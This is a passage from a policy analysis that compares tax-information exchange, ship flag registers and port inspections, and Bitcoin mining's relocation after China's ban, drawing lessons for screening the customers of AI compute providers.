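Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In 2013 the G20 asked the OECD to design a general system, and in 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). It requires banks to find out where each customer is resident for tax purposes. If that is another country, the bank reports the balance, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority, which passes them on once a year to the customer's home country. The reports do not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. When the account belongs to a company that only holds investments,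 the bank must also identify the people who control it.

The standard avoided the main weakness of the 2009 treaties, because a haven that joined could exchange information with many countries without negotiating a separate treaty with each. The first countries began collecting data in January 2016 and exchanging it in September 2017. By March 2025, 126 jurisdictions had signed up, according to Oxfam. Automatic exchange covered 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to the regulatory news service RegFollower's summary of the OECD-backed forum's 2025 annual report.

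To join, a country must also be able to send information back. The rule leaves havens' customers fewer places to hide, but it excludes some poor countries whose tax offices cannot collect and protect the data. Parrinello adds that some members choose not to share with developing countries. A country can therefore be excluded because it is poor, even when its richest residents keep their money in a haven that is a member.

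### What automatic exchange changed

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) measured the standard's early effects by comparing deposits in havens and non-havens between late 2014 and the third quarter of 2017. The haven deposits were those that residents of EU and OECD countries held in Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man, Jersey, Luxembourg and Switzerland. The havens passed their CRS laws at different times, which helped to separate the laws' effect from other events. After the laws passed, deposits in the havens fell by 11.9% relative to deposits in non-havens, or about $46 billion in all. Excluding EU members, which had already been exchanging some information, the fall was 27.9%.

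Evasion can fall even when deposits don't, because people can keep money in a haven and pay the tax on it. This seems to have happened on a large scale. Research using Danish tax data, which Parrinello summarises, found that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of the gap between the tax Danes owed on offshore wealth and what they paid. Denmark has a capable tax authority, and Parrinello warns that other countries may not do as well.

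*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) found that offshore wealth has stayed roughly stable relative to the world economy since 2001. Switzerland's share has fallen, while the shares of Asian financial centres, Britain and the United States have grown. Oxfam puts the total at $13.25 trillion in 2023 and the untaxed part at 2% to 4% of world output, or roughly $2 trillion to $4 trillion. It says the untaxed part dropped sharply after automatic exchange of bank information began but has fallen more slowly since 2018.

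These estimates are very uncertain. The Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) estimates undeclared offshore wealth alone at about $13.6 trillion, more than Oxfam's figure for all offshore wealth. The Danish result deserves more weight because it rests on tax records, but it covers only one small country.

Havens also report less than they should. According to Parrinello, the wealth they report under the standard is about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Some of this gap may come from errors in the estimates, but researchers have also found several ways people avoid being reported.

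One way to avoid reporting is to pass the duty to someone with less reason to carry it out. Bomare and Collin analysed leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man and found that the bank did not have to report 81% of the wealth owned by residents of countries in the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). The rules let the bank leave reporting to investment funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the clients controlled, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves. A cloud company that rents chips to a reseller, and relies on the reseller to check the final user, would have the same problem.

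A company can also call itself an active business, which exempts it from naming its owners. Bank staff are supposed to check this claim, but they may prefer to keep the client. Some people have sold their financial assets and bought property, which the standard does not yet cover. About $45 billion, or 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, went into British real estate. Others have bought citizenship in another country, sometimes for as little as $100,000, so that their bank reports to the wrong government.

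Parrinello cites a 2023 study by Alstadsæter, Casi, Miethe and Stage, which found that the standard increased the return of money to its home country by up to 73% where havens enforced it strongly, but not at all where they enforced it weakly. A member that does not check its banks is therefore about as useful to customers who want secrecy as a country that never joined.

### The United States stays out

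The United States has the world's largest financial centre and has not joined the CRS. It has little to gain by joining, because FATCA already gives it information on its own taxpayers. It sends less in return. Casi and colleagues explain that other countries can learn about interest on deposits their residents hold as individuals, and about some income from American investments. They do not learn who ultimately owns a company that only holds investments. The EU Tax Observatory's *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026) points out that even this exchange requires a particular type of agreement, which some countries do not have.

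It has also been easy to set up an anonymous company in the United States. Casi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent 2,336 enquiries to American firms that form companies for clients. Only 62 of the replies asked for photo identification.

Some of the money that left the havens may have gone to the United States. Using the same banking data, Casi and colleagues compared foreign deposits in the United States with those in other countries that are not havens. After the standard took effect in most countries, these US deposits were 10.9%, or about $60 billion, higher than expected from the comparison. According to a 2021 summary by NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, the published version of the study estimated that about $45 billion left the havens and about $55 billion arrived in the United States.

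The data show totals, not individual depositors' transfers, so they cannot prove that the money that left the six havens went to the United States. More money arrived in the United States than left the havens, so at least some of it came from elsewhere. The estimate also depends on a single country, which makes it sensitive to anything else that happened there. American interest rates began to rise in December 2015, just before the standard took effect in many countries, and that alone could have attracted deposits. Still, tax evaders had an obvious reason to move their money to the United States, and the finding is consistent with the longer-term growth in the American share of offshore wealth.

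In 2020 Casi and colleagues listed about a dozen countries besides the United States that were outside the standard, including Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt and Vietnam. They said such countries generally could not offer an attractive and stable financial sector. This fits Dharmapala and Hines's argument that people want a haven they can trust. A country with weak courts and an unstable currency may gain few customers by staying out, even when there are few other places left to hide money.

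Other governments have had little success changing the American position. The G20 could threaten small havens with sanctions, but the United States is a member of the G20, and no bank can easily give up doing business there. *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion*, a comment in a law journal, proposes adding a penalty like FATCA's to the CRS to put pressure on countries and institutions that stay out. To use that penalty against the United States, many governments would have to accept a financial dispute with the country whose market made FATCA effective.

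### What carries over to computing

A bank can transfer a deposit in seconds, and deposits in Cyprus grew by 60% in about two and a half years. Demand displaced by customer-screening rules would move much more slowly to a compute haven with no idle chips, because the haven would have to build data centres first.

The customer can move its work quickly if suitable chips are free elsewhere, though a very large dataset takes longer to copy and the software may need changes to run on different chips. Small jobs are the easiest to move. Training one of the most capable models is much harder to move at short notice because it requires a large block of chips, which the customer has usually reserved well in advance.

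Banks have to classify hundreds of millions of accounts, but screening would also involve far fewer customers, since a threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed would cover only a small number of developers. Regulators could examine each developer closely, and might notice if one suddenly stopped renting chips. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the work of running models would make screening more like bank reporting, with more resellers and shell companies to look through.

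Governments have a reason to use bank reports on their residents' hidden accounts, because the information helps them collect more tax. But the home government of a company that rents chips abroad may not object to what the company is doing, and may even be paying for it. In that case, sending the report to the home government would achieve nothing. The reports would have to go to the states that want the screening, which a host state may find much harder to accept than helping a foreign tax office with that country's own taxpayers.

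Delays would also do more harm in AI screening than in tax reporting. Countries exchange information under the Common Reporting Standard once a year, and a tax office that finds an account late can often still collect the tax with interest and a penalty. But if a government learns a year late that someone has trained a dangerous model, the developer may already have copied it elsewhere. A screening regime would therefore have to check customers before they start and monitor their usage while they work, which would make it depend even more than bank reporting on how well each host state enforces the rules.

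## Ships registered under flags of convenience

The exchange of bank information relies on each haven to check its own banks. With ships, other governments can do some of the checking, because even a ship from the laxest register has to enter ports, where officials can inspect and detain it. These inspections appear to have raised standards on the largest registers. They have had much less effect on the several hundred old tankers that now carry sanctioned oil between ports willing to accept them.

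### How a ship gets its nationality

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it and allows it to fly the national flag, known as the flag state. On the high seas, which belong to no state, the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over the ship. Its law covers safety, working conditions and pollution on board, and other states may not board the ship without its consent, except in a few cases such as piracy. In return, the flag state is supposed to keep the ship under effective control.

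Each state sets its own conditions for registering ships. Many used to require owners to be nationals, but an open register accepts foreign owners who pay a fee and meet a few requirements. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, gives the example of a Greek company's ship that has no connection with Liberia and never goes there, but is legally Liberian. The owner gets low taxes, a free choice of crew, lighter rules and often some secrecy. The state earns revenue with very little effort, since it can hire a private company to run the register. American companies run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registers.

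Three of these registers now account for about 45% of the world's shipping capacity. According to *Maritime and other transport*, a statistical page from the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, the world's ships could carry 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026. Liberia's register accounted for 447 million tons (about 18%), Panama's for 350 million (about 14%) and the Marshall Islands' for 318 million (about 13%). Greek companies owned 397 million tons of capacity, more than those of any other country.

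Governments made early attempts to limit the practice. In 1956 the United Nations' International Law Commission proposed that a ship should need a "genuine link" with its flag state before other states had to recognise its nationality. Two years later, a diplomatic conference kept the requirement for a genuine link but no longer tied recognition to it. The current UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires a genuine link, but does not define the term or specify what happens if a ship has none.

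In the 1999 *Saiga* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea removed most of the remaining force of the requirement for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Guinea argued that it need not recognise the ship as belonging to Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because that state had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties and does not give other states grounds to challenge a registration. A government that suspects poor control can report the matter to the flag state, which may itself be neglecting its duties.

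Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, thinks the genuine link was a poor test. A small state such as the Marshall Islands can supervise foreign-owned ships through a few offices, reputable private inspection firms and the threat of striking bad ships off the register. He proposes asking instead whether a flag state is willing to control its ships, and letting other states disregard its exclusive jurisdiction if it plainly is not. This would be difficult to reconcile with the 1999 judgment.

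### How port inspections work

Port state control avoids the problem of flags of convenience by relying on the country a ship visits rather than the country where it is registered. A government has full authority over its own harbours, so it can make entry or departure depend on the ship's condition. Fourteen European countries agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU). It now has 27 members, including Canada but not counting Russia, whose membership has been suspended since 2022.

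The *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (Paris MoU, 2019) commits members to inspect foreign ships "without discrimination as to flag". A shared database gives each ship a risk profile, which determines how soon and how thoroughly inspectors examine it. They check whether the ship complies with international treaties on safety, pollution and working conditions. If they find something clearly hazardous, they can detain the ship until the owner repairs it or, in some cases, sends it to a suitable repair yard. The owner must pay for the inspection before the ship can leave, and an appeal does not lift the detention.

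Members ban a ship from their ports if its flag has a poor overall record and they have detained it more than twice in three years. For a flag with a middling record, the period is two years. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second a year.

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults during 9,879 of them, detained ships in 688 and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from about 3% in 2019, and the report found no single type of fault behind the increase. Other regions have their own agreements, and members of the Asia-Pacific one carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

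The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on the last three years. The calculation takes a detention rate of 7% as its yardstick and allows for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the black list, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the white list. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025, so its limits were 369 and 433. It had 338 detentions, which put it on the white list. The lists affect business because a poorly ranked flag raises a ship's risk profile and brings more inspections. This gives the owner of a sound ship a reason to leave a register with many unsound ones.

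| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag state could try to protect its ships from all this by refusing to ratify the treaties. To counter this, the treaties include a rule of "no more favourable treatment". Under this rule, a ship from a state outside a convention has to meet an equivalent standard when it visits a member's port, even though it does not carry the convention's certificates. Risk4Sea's *Ships of Non-Parties*, which reproduces official guidance for inspectors, lists the rule in conventions on safety, loading, pollution and crew training, among others. The ship's owner therefore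 gains nothing in that port from the flag state's refusal to ratify, and the ship may be delayed while inspectors check what a certificate would have shown.

### Why a port standard can spread

Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) explains why shipping rules can reach ships whose flag states never wanted them, using the example of oil pollution from tankers. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for balance and later pump it out with the remaining oil. Early treaties limited how much oil a tanker could release, but hardly anyone could check what it released far from land. The MARPOL convention of the 1970s required large new tankers to have separate tanks for the seawater, and an inspector can see whether a ship has them.

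A tanker is worth more if it can trade almost anywhere. When only a few ports require separate ballast tanks, an owner can avoid those ports. Once many do, a ship without the tanks is hard to employ, so owners pay for them wherever they register. Each state that joins the treaty makes staying out less attractive to the others, and past a certain point the rest join or comply without further pressure. MARPOL could take effect only after at least 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it, so enough ports were likely to apply the standard from the start. The treaty now covers almost the entire world fleet.

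A simple illustration, with assumptions that are not Barrett's, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a share s of oil ports demands the standard and every route between a loading port and an unloading port is equally common. A tanker without the tanks can use a route only if neither port demands them, so the share of routes open to it is

(1 − s)²

If half of the ports demand the standard, a ship without the tanks can use only a quarter of the routes, and if four-fifths do, it can use only 4%. If the tanks cost a tenth of the ship's earnings, and those earnings fall in proportion to the routes it loses, complying becomes worthwhile once just over 5% of ports demand the standard. In practice the owner could move the ship to the remaining routes, so the threshold would be higher, but each new port that demanded the standard would still close routes both to and from it.

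### Better large registers and a bad fringe

If ports can enforce standards on visiting ships, registers should compete less on lax rules. DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, found a race to the middle, in which inspections, union action and trade restrictions pushed open registers to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registers for international trade. A small group of registers still had poor standards.

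*How the squeeze on standards enables small flags to flourish* (Winchester, 2001) describes how the fringe of small registers formed. Panama, Liberia and other large registers began to remove ships that were likely to fail inspections, because such ships endangered the rest of their business. The owners then had to scrap their ships or find another flag, and new registers such as those of Belize, Bolivia, Cambodia and Equatorial Guinea accepted them. Some owners helped to set up the new registers. The stricter the large registers became, the more business there was for a state that accepted ships without scrutiny. Similarly, a state that stayed out of customer-screening rules for AI computing after others had adopted them could attract the customers those states turned away.

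Current figures fit this description well. The three largest open registers are all on the Paris white list. The ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5% of inspections between 2023 and 2025 but about 20% of detentions. Marine Link's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) summarises an industry table from January 2026 that shows no more than one potential weakness, out of 19 criteria, for each of the five largest open registers. The shipping industry has an interest in that result, but the inspection data are consistent with it.

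Panama's ship register recently improved under pressure. It found that ships over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of its detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. It set age limits for new registrations and removed sanctioned tankers, and its fleet shrank by 1.9%. In 2026 it moved from the grey list to the white list. However, a register can lower its detention rate simply by removing bad ships, which may then sail in the same condition under another flag.

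Vuillemey gives a much less favourable account of the industry as a whole. Flags of convenience accounted for 19.6% of container-ship tonnage in 1980 and 82.3% in 2019. He followed 1,715 large ships from construction to the end of their working lives and found that owners changed flags more often when freight rates were low. In the three months after losing a ship at sea, companies also became more likely to move their other ships to a new flag. He takes this as evidence that owners use these flags to avoid the cost of complying with rules and paying possible damages.

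These findings are compatible with DeSombre, since a cheaper flag can still have higher standards than it did in 1990, but they cover things that port inspectors never see. Almost 90% of registered shipowners are companies with a single ship, so victims of an accident may have nothing to claim except the wreck. In 2019, more than half of the ships sent for scrapping made their last voyage under a newly acquired flag, probably to hide where they came from. Port control has raised the standards that inspectors check on board, but owners have apparently kept looking for savings elsewhere.

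A register can also have safe ships and know very little about its customers. Watterson, Osborne and Grant (2020), in *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion*, found that most ships involved in evading sanctions at sea used open registers, and they argue that these registers generally lack adequate ways to detect evasion. This result is probably more important for customer screening than good safety scores, which are weak evidence that a register knows its customers.

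### Tankers that avoid the inspectors

Western governments capped the price of Russian crude oil at the end of 2022. Since then, a large fleet of old tankers has carried much of the oil outside the usual insurance and inspection systems. Estimates of the fleet's size range from about 600 ships to more than 700. France's defence minister says the fleet carries about 80% of Russia's oil exports, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

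The simple calculation above assumed that voyages link ports at random, but these ships sail between an exporter that wants to sell and importers that want to buy. Port control catches so few of them because, if the ports at both ends accept a ship, it hardly matters how many others would refuse it. The Paris MoU concedes that substandard ships can pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so avoid its inspections.

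These tankers have changed flags repeatedly. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho describes how, in 2018, Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its register. By 2024 the sanctioned fleet had made it the fastest-growing register by tonnage. The European Union and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025, apparently with little effect on its business at first. Comoros, unlike Gabon, responded to similar scrutiny by taking away private operators' authority to register ships and having the government issue all certificates.

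As more registers refuse them, some shipowners use a false flag, meaning that the registration, or even the whole register, is fraudulent. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had identified 587 such ships by December 2026, and nearly 40 states had reported misuse of their flags. In 2025 the agency was working on voluntary guidelines for registers, partly to prevent such fraud, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025).

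A ship flying a false flag has no nationality, so no flag state can object when a foreign warship stops it to check its papers. Governments have started to take advantage of this. In June 2026, after sustained European pressure, Cameroon removed about 36 ships from its register, including the tanker *Smyrtos*. British forces boarded and detained the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel later that month (Morgan, 2026, *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement*). By the end of August, European Union forces had boarded six suspect tankers to verify their flags (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*).

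Boarding a ship does not necessarily stop it from trading. On 1 December 2026 a Spanish naval team boarded the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and let it continue. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the law of the sea allows a warship to check such a ship's nationality but does not automatically allow it to seize the ship over sanctions. The *Smyrtos*, however, was in British territorial waters in the English Channel, where British agencies had domestic powers to act. Three days after the *Soufia 1* boarding, 17 states, Ukraine and the European Union promised at a meeting in Paris to increase boardings and inspections.

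### What would serve as a port for data centres

Foreign inspectors can check a ship when it enters their port, but a data centre stays in the host state. That state controls the land and usually the electricity, so outsiders have leverage only if they control something else the data centre needs. Control over advanced chips is the closest equivalent to control over a port, since the United States can attach conditions to their export. It could apply the rule of no more favourable treatment by requiring the same customer screening at every data centre that receives the chips, whether or not the host state has joined a regime. States would then gain little by staying out.

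A ship returns to port many times during a working life of 20 years or more, and inspectors can examine it each time. A data centre may buy chips only once every few years, so chip sales might be more comparable to shipbuilding than to port visits. China, South Korea and Japan built 91% of the tonnage completed in 2025, yet governments concerned about how ships operate still rely on ports. A shipyard has little influence after delivery. Control over chips would likewise weaken between purchases, unless the supplier could also withhold repairs or software, or had a right to inspect.

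Shipping is also easier to control because a tanker needs a willing port at each end of its voyage. Each port that enforces a standard therefore closes many routes to ships that don't meet it. A data centre needs only one willing supplier of chips. While a single state and its partners control the best chips, they can impose a standard without waiting for a treaty to gain enough members that other states want to join. If a second supplier offered good enough chips, a haven could buy from it and ignore the first.

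Data centres would also be harder to inspect than tankers. Barrett's tanker standard worked partly because anyone on board could see the tanks. A rack of servers looks the same whoever is renting it, so an inspector would need usage logs and customer records, and some way to tell whether they were genuine. The one-ship companies and false registrations suggest that a determined evader would work hardest to hide the customer's identity.

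### Data centres at sea and in orbit

A data centre on a ship or satellite could fall under the jurisdiction of the state where the vessel or satellite is registered, which would make the comparison with flags literal. That state would not need spare land or electricity of its own. Power shortages limit how much business a small haven on land can accept, but that safeguard would not apply to a state that only provides registration.

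Which state can regulate a floating data centre depends on its distance from land. Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, the coastal state is sovereign, so a barge moored there has much the same legal position as a building on land. Out to 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over installations used for economic purposes, although lawyers could argue about whether a ship that stays in one place for years has become an installation. Farther out, a ship is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state. It would still need power, maintenance and a link to its customers, mostly from companies under other governments' jurisdiction.

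The best-known early floating and underwater data centres stayed close to shore. Microsoft kept a container with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The American company Nautilus opened a data centre on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, in 2021. At less than 10 megawatts, it was too small for a large training run by Egan and Heim's standard. Chinese companies have since put commercial data centres underwater near Hainan and Shanghai. All of these sites are within the ordinary jurisdiction of the coastal state, and their builders wanted cheap cooling or space, not a lenient flag.

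The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction over an object in orbit to the state that registers it, and requires governments to authorise and continuously supervise what their companies do in space. Open registers would be harder to set up for satellites than for ships, because only a launching state may register a space object. A launching state is one that launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they have to agree on which one registers the object. A small country could try to qualify by arranging a launch from abroad, but it would become liable for damage the satellite caused.

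The computers sent into orbit by the end of 2025 were tiny. In May 2025 China launched 12 satellites for a planned computing network of about 2,800. In November the American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip and used it to train a very small language model. Reaching the reporting threshold in President Biden's order would take tens of thousands of such chips running for months. Companies plan to put far more computing in orbit. Google announced two test satellites for 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

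A company that tried to escape screening by putting a data centre in orbit would still need chips and a rocket. The United States is a launching state for any satellite launched from Florida, whoever owns it, and American regulators review the payload before they license the launch. They could therefore check the data centre much as port authorities check a foreign ship, but only once, before launch.

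## Bitcoin mining after China's ban of 2021

In mid-2021 China, then the world's largest host of Bitcoin mining, banned it. The ban is the closest precedent for how fast computing hardware moves when a large host country forces it out. Within six months the network had regained nearly all the computing power it lost, much of it in other countries. However, a ban gives owners a much stronger reason to move than customer screening would. China ordered them to stop mining, whereas screening would let them keep their machines running but turn away some of the people who rent them.

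Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find a valid answer earns new coins. A machine earns the same wherever it is, but electricity makes up more than 80% of a mining company's cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Miners therefore go where power is cheap.

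### Where the machines went

China was losing its lead before the ban. Its share of the world's hashrate, the number of guesses all miners make per second, fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). In June the total hashrate dropped by 38%, which a later update, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), says was roughly China's share just before the crackdown. Recorded mining in China then fell to zero.

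| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

Bitcoin's total mining power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

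Chinese miners were used to moving. Every rainy season many took their machines from Xinjiang, in the north-west, to Sichuan for its cheap hydropower. In 2020 this migration raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 14.9% to 61.1%.

Some of the recovery in mining came from new machines, which miners bought as the price of Bitcoin rose, rather than from old hardware that had moved. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses customs records to track exports of mining machines from China and Hong Kong. It finds that the median country's imports of these machines grew by 43% in 2021.

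Most of the growth went to the United States, where capacity rose from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to 71 in January 2022. Georgia, Texas and Kentucky together had more than half of the US capacity. Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that cheap electricity, spare hosting capacity and favourable state laws attracted the miners. Russia has vast energy reserves and borders China, but its capacity fell from 13.6 exahashes per second in August 2021 to 8.7 in January 2022, possibly because its central bank was campaigning to outlaw mining. The miners' preference for the United States fits Dharmapala and Hines's argument that investors want a host they can trust.

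### Why the map can mislead

Most miners join a pool, which combines their guesses and shares out the coins. The pool can see each miner's internet address. The Cambridge centre collected locations from four pools that together had about 37% of the world's hashrate. Its map is therefore accurate only if miners connect from their real locations and the miners in those four pools are spread geographically like the rest.

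Miners can hide their location by connecting through a server in another country. In August 2021 the map showed 4.7% of the world's mining in Ireland and 4.5% in Germany, although there was little or no evidence of mining on that scale in either country.

After two months at zero, China's recorded hashrate jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September 2021, or 22% of the world total. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. Cambridge Judge Business School thinks many Chinese miners had probably kept working behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If so, some of the capacity that other countries seemed to gain that summer had never left China. The 38% fall in the world total is more reliable, because it can be estimated from how quickly miners solve the network's puzzles, without knowing where they are.

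The Cambridge map ends in January 2022. Customs records are harder to falsify than internet addresses, but they cannot show mining inside China because the machines come from there. Other evidence suggests that mining in China has continued. Hashrate Index, an industry tracker, put the country's share at 14% in October 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* (Spirkovski) reports that the machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Even a government with tight control over its territory could not stop small, scattered sites. States that adopt customer screening might have similar trouble with small data centres.

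### Kazakhstan withdraws its welcome

Kazakhstan wanted the miners that China expelled. McGregor (2021) writes in *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* that the country had invested hundreds of millions of dollars to support mining since 2019, and that a government report in October 2021 predicted $1.5 billion in tax from mining over five years.

Kazakhstan's electricity grid could not keep up. Demand usually grew by 1% or 2% a year, but in 2021 it grew by about 8%, and officials blamed mining. The country's 50 registered miners used around 600 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cryptocurrency miners fled China for Kazakhstan, now they're causing power shortages* (2021). The government thought illegal miners might be using twice that, which would bring the total to as much as 1,800 megawatts, about a tenth of the country's peak demand in December 2025.

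In September 2021 Kazakhstan's energy minister proposed limiting each mining site to 1 megawatt and the whole industry to 100 megawatts, as Kumenov reported in *Kazakhstan to restrict crypto miners amid power shortages*. The industry objected because registered miners alone were using six times the proposed industry limit. The government instead allowed the grid operator, KEGOC, to cut miners off during shortages, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). KEGOC had begun rationing in October, after three coal-fired power plants shut down. Xive, a hosting company, had no power about half of the time, then 80% of the time, then all of the time, and it closed the larger of its two sites.

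In November President Tokayev complained that Kazakhstan ranked second in the world for mining but saw practically no financial return. The following January the authorities cut off miners' electricity until the end of the month, according to Forkast's *Kazakhstan cuts off power for crypto mining amid blackouts*. Kazakhstan's recorded hashrate that month was only 9% below its October peak, but the map's data end too early to show the full effect. In the Cambridge centre's 2024 survey of 49 mining companies, Kazakhstan had 2.6% of the reported activity. The survey probably understates its share, because American miners were much more likely to respond.

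Kazakhstan's government then wrote permanent rules. It raised taxes on mining, and since April 2023 the law has required miners to hold a licence. Miners could buy only surplus electricity, according to DigitalMoneyBox's *Crypto Miners in Kazakhstan to Buy Only Surplus Power*. They also had to sell at least half of their coins through licensed local exchanges from 2024, and at least three-quarters from 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Kazakhstan Introduces New Regulation of Digital Assets* (2023).

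Mining has brought Kazakhstan's government much less money than it hoped. Miners pay a levy of 2 tenge (about half a US cent) per kilowatt-hour, on top of corporate income tax. Tax revenue from mining was 22.4 billion tenge in 2025, according to *Сколько налогов заплатили майнеры в Казахстане за прошлый год* (Belousova, 2026). That is about $50 million at the September 2026 exchange rate, or a sixth of the yearly average that the 2021 report predicted.

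Kazakhstan has since become more welcoming again. In 2025 it dropped the rule on selling coins locally. In July 2026 it set aside 300 megawatts from a coal plant in Ekibastuz for large miners, who get electricity at regulated prices and give part of their coins to a state reserve. *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026) explains that each site must have at least 150 megawatts at a single address, so there is room for two sites at most.

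The government also plans up to a gigawatt of AI data centres in Ekibastuz, with the first 304 megawatts due in 2027, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan's Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (2026). In 2025 Kazakhstan still generated slightly less electricity than it used, although KEGOC expects a surplus of 2.8 gigawatts by 2029. Investors will presumably want firm guarantees of supply after what happened to the miners. A compute haven that never adopted screening rules could still fail its tenants in the same way if its own citizens needed the electricity.

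### Miners who turn to AI

The United States had about 38% of the world's Bitcoin mining in late 2025, Russia 15.5% and China 14%. Some mining companies have started to host AI chips. They already have grid connections, land and people who can run a large site, but their mining machines cannot run AI models because the chips perform only one kind of calculation.

The Cambridge survey found that in June 2024 the miners surveyed devoted only 0.46% of their power capacity, about 34 megawatts, to high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. Individual deals have since been much larger. Core Scientific agreed to provide about 500 megawatts for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In August 2025 another miner, TeraWulf, leased out a further 160 megawatts in New York, according to BeBeez. These deals make the 2024 figure badly out of date, but a few large contracts are not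 enough to establish how many miners have followed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance considers conversion infeasible for many miners because of the capital, expertise and permits it requires.

### How AI data centres differ

The Cambridge centre compared the economics of mining with those of two kinds of AI business, partly using estimates from the bank J.P. Morgan. In the first, a company provides the building and power for other companies' chips. In the second, it also owns the chips and rents them out.

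| | Bitcoin mining | Hosting others' AI chips | Renting out AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost per megawatt | $0.24–1.2 million | $9 million | $40 million |
| Revenue per megawatt-hour | $80–151 | $120–400 | $1,600–4,000 |
| Electricity cost per megawatt-hour | $25–70 | $20–25 | $70–80 |
| Years to recover the investment | 1.1–2.6 | 2.7–10.8 | 1.2–3.0 |

Kazakhstan's registered miners used an average of 12 megawatts each. Worldwide, 16 data-centre sites now exceed a gigawatt, according to RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. A miner who has to leave can divide the machines among a dozen small sites. A company that only runs trained models can do the same, but frontier training is much harder to split up.

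A modern mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so at $1.2 million per megawatt it costs roughly $4,200, including its share of the site. Eight leading Nvidia processors, enough for one AI server, cost $240,000 to $320,000. The higher price does not make AI hardware less mobile, because shipping costs are tiny compared with the server's value, and the owner loses far more revenue for each day it stands idle than the owner of a mining machine would.

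Bitcoin mining machines are self-contained, about the size of a shoebox, and exchange so little data with their pool that an ordinary internet connection is enough. AI servers need racks, very fast links between servers, and often liquid cooling piped directly to the chips, so their owner cannot put them in a warehouse and switch them on within weeks, as a miner can. These requirements delay a move much less if a suitable data centre already stands empty.

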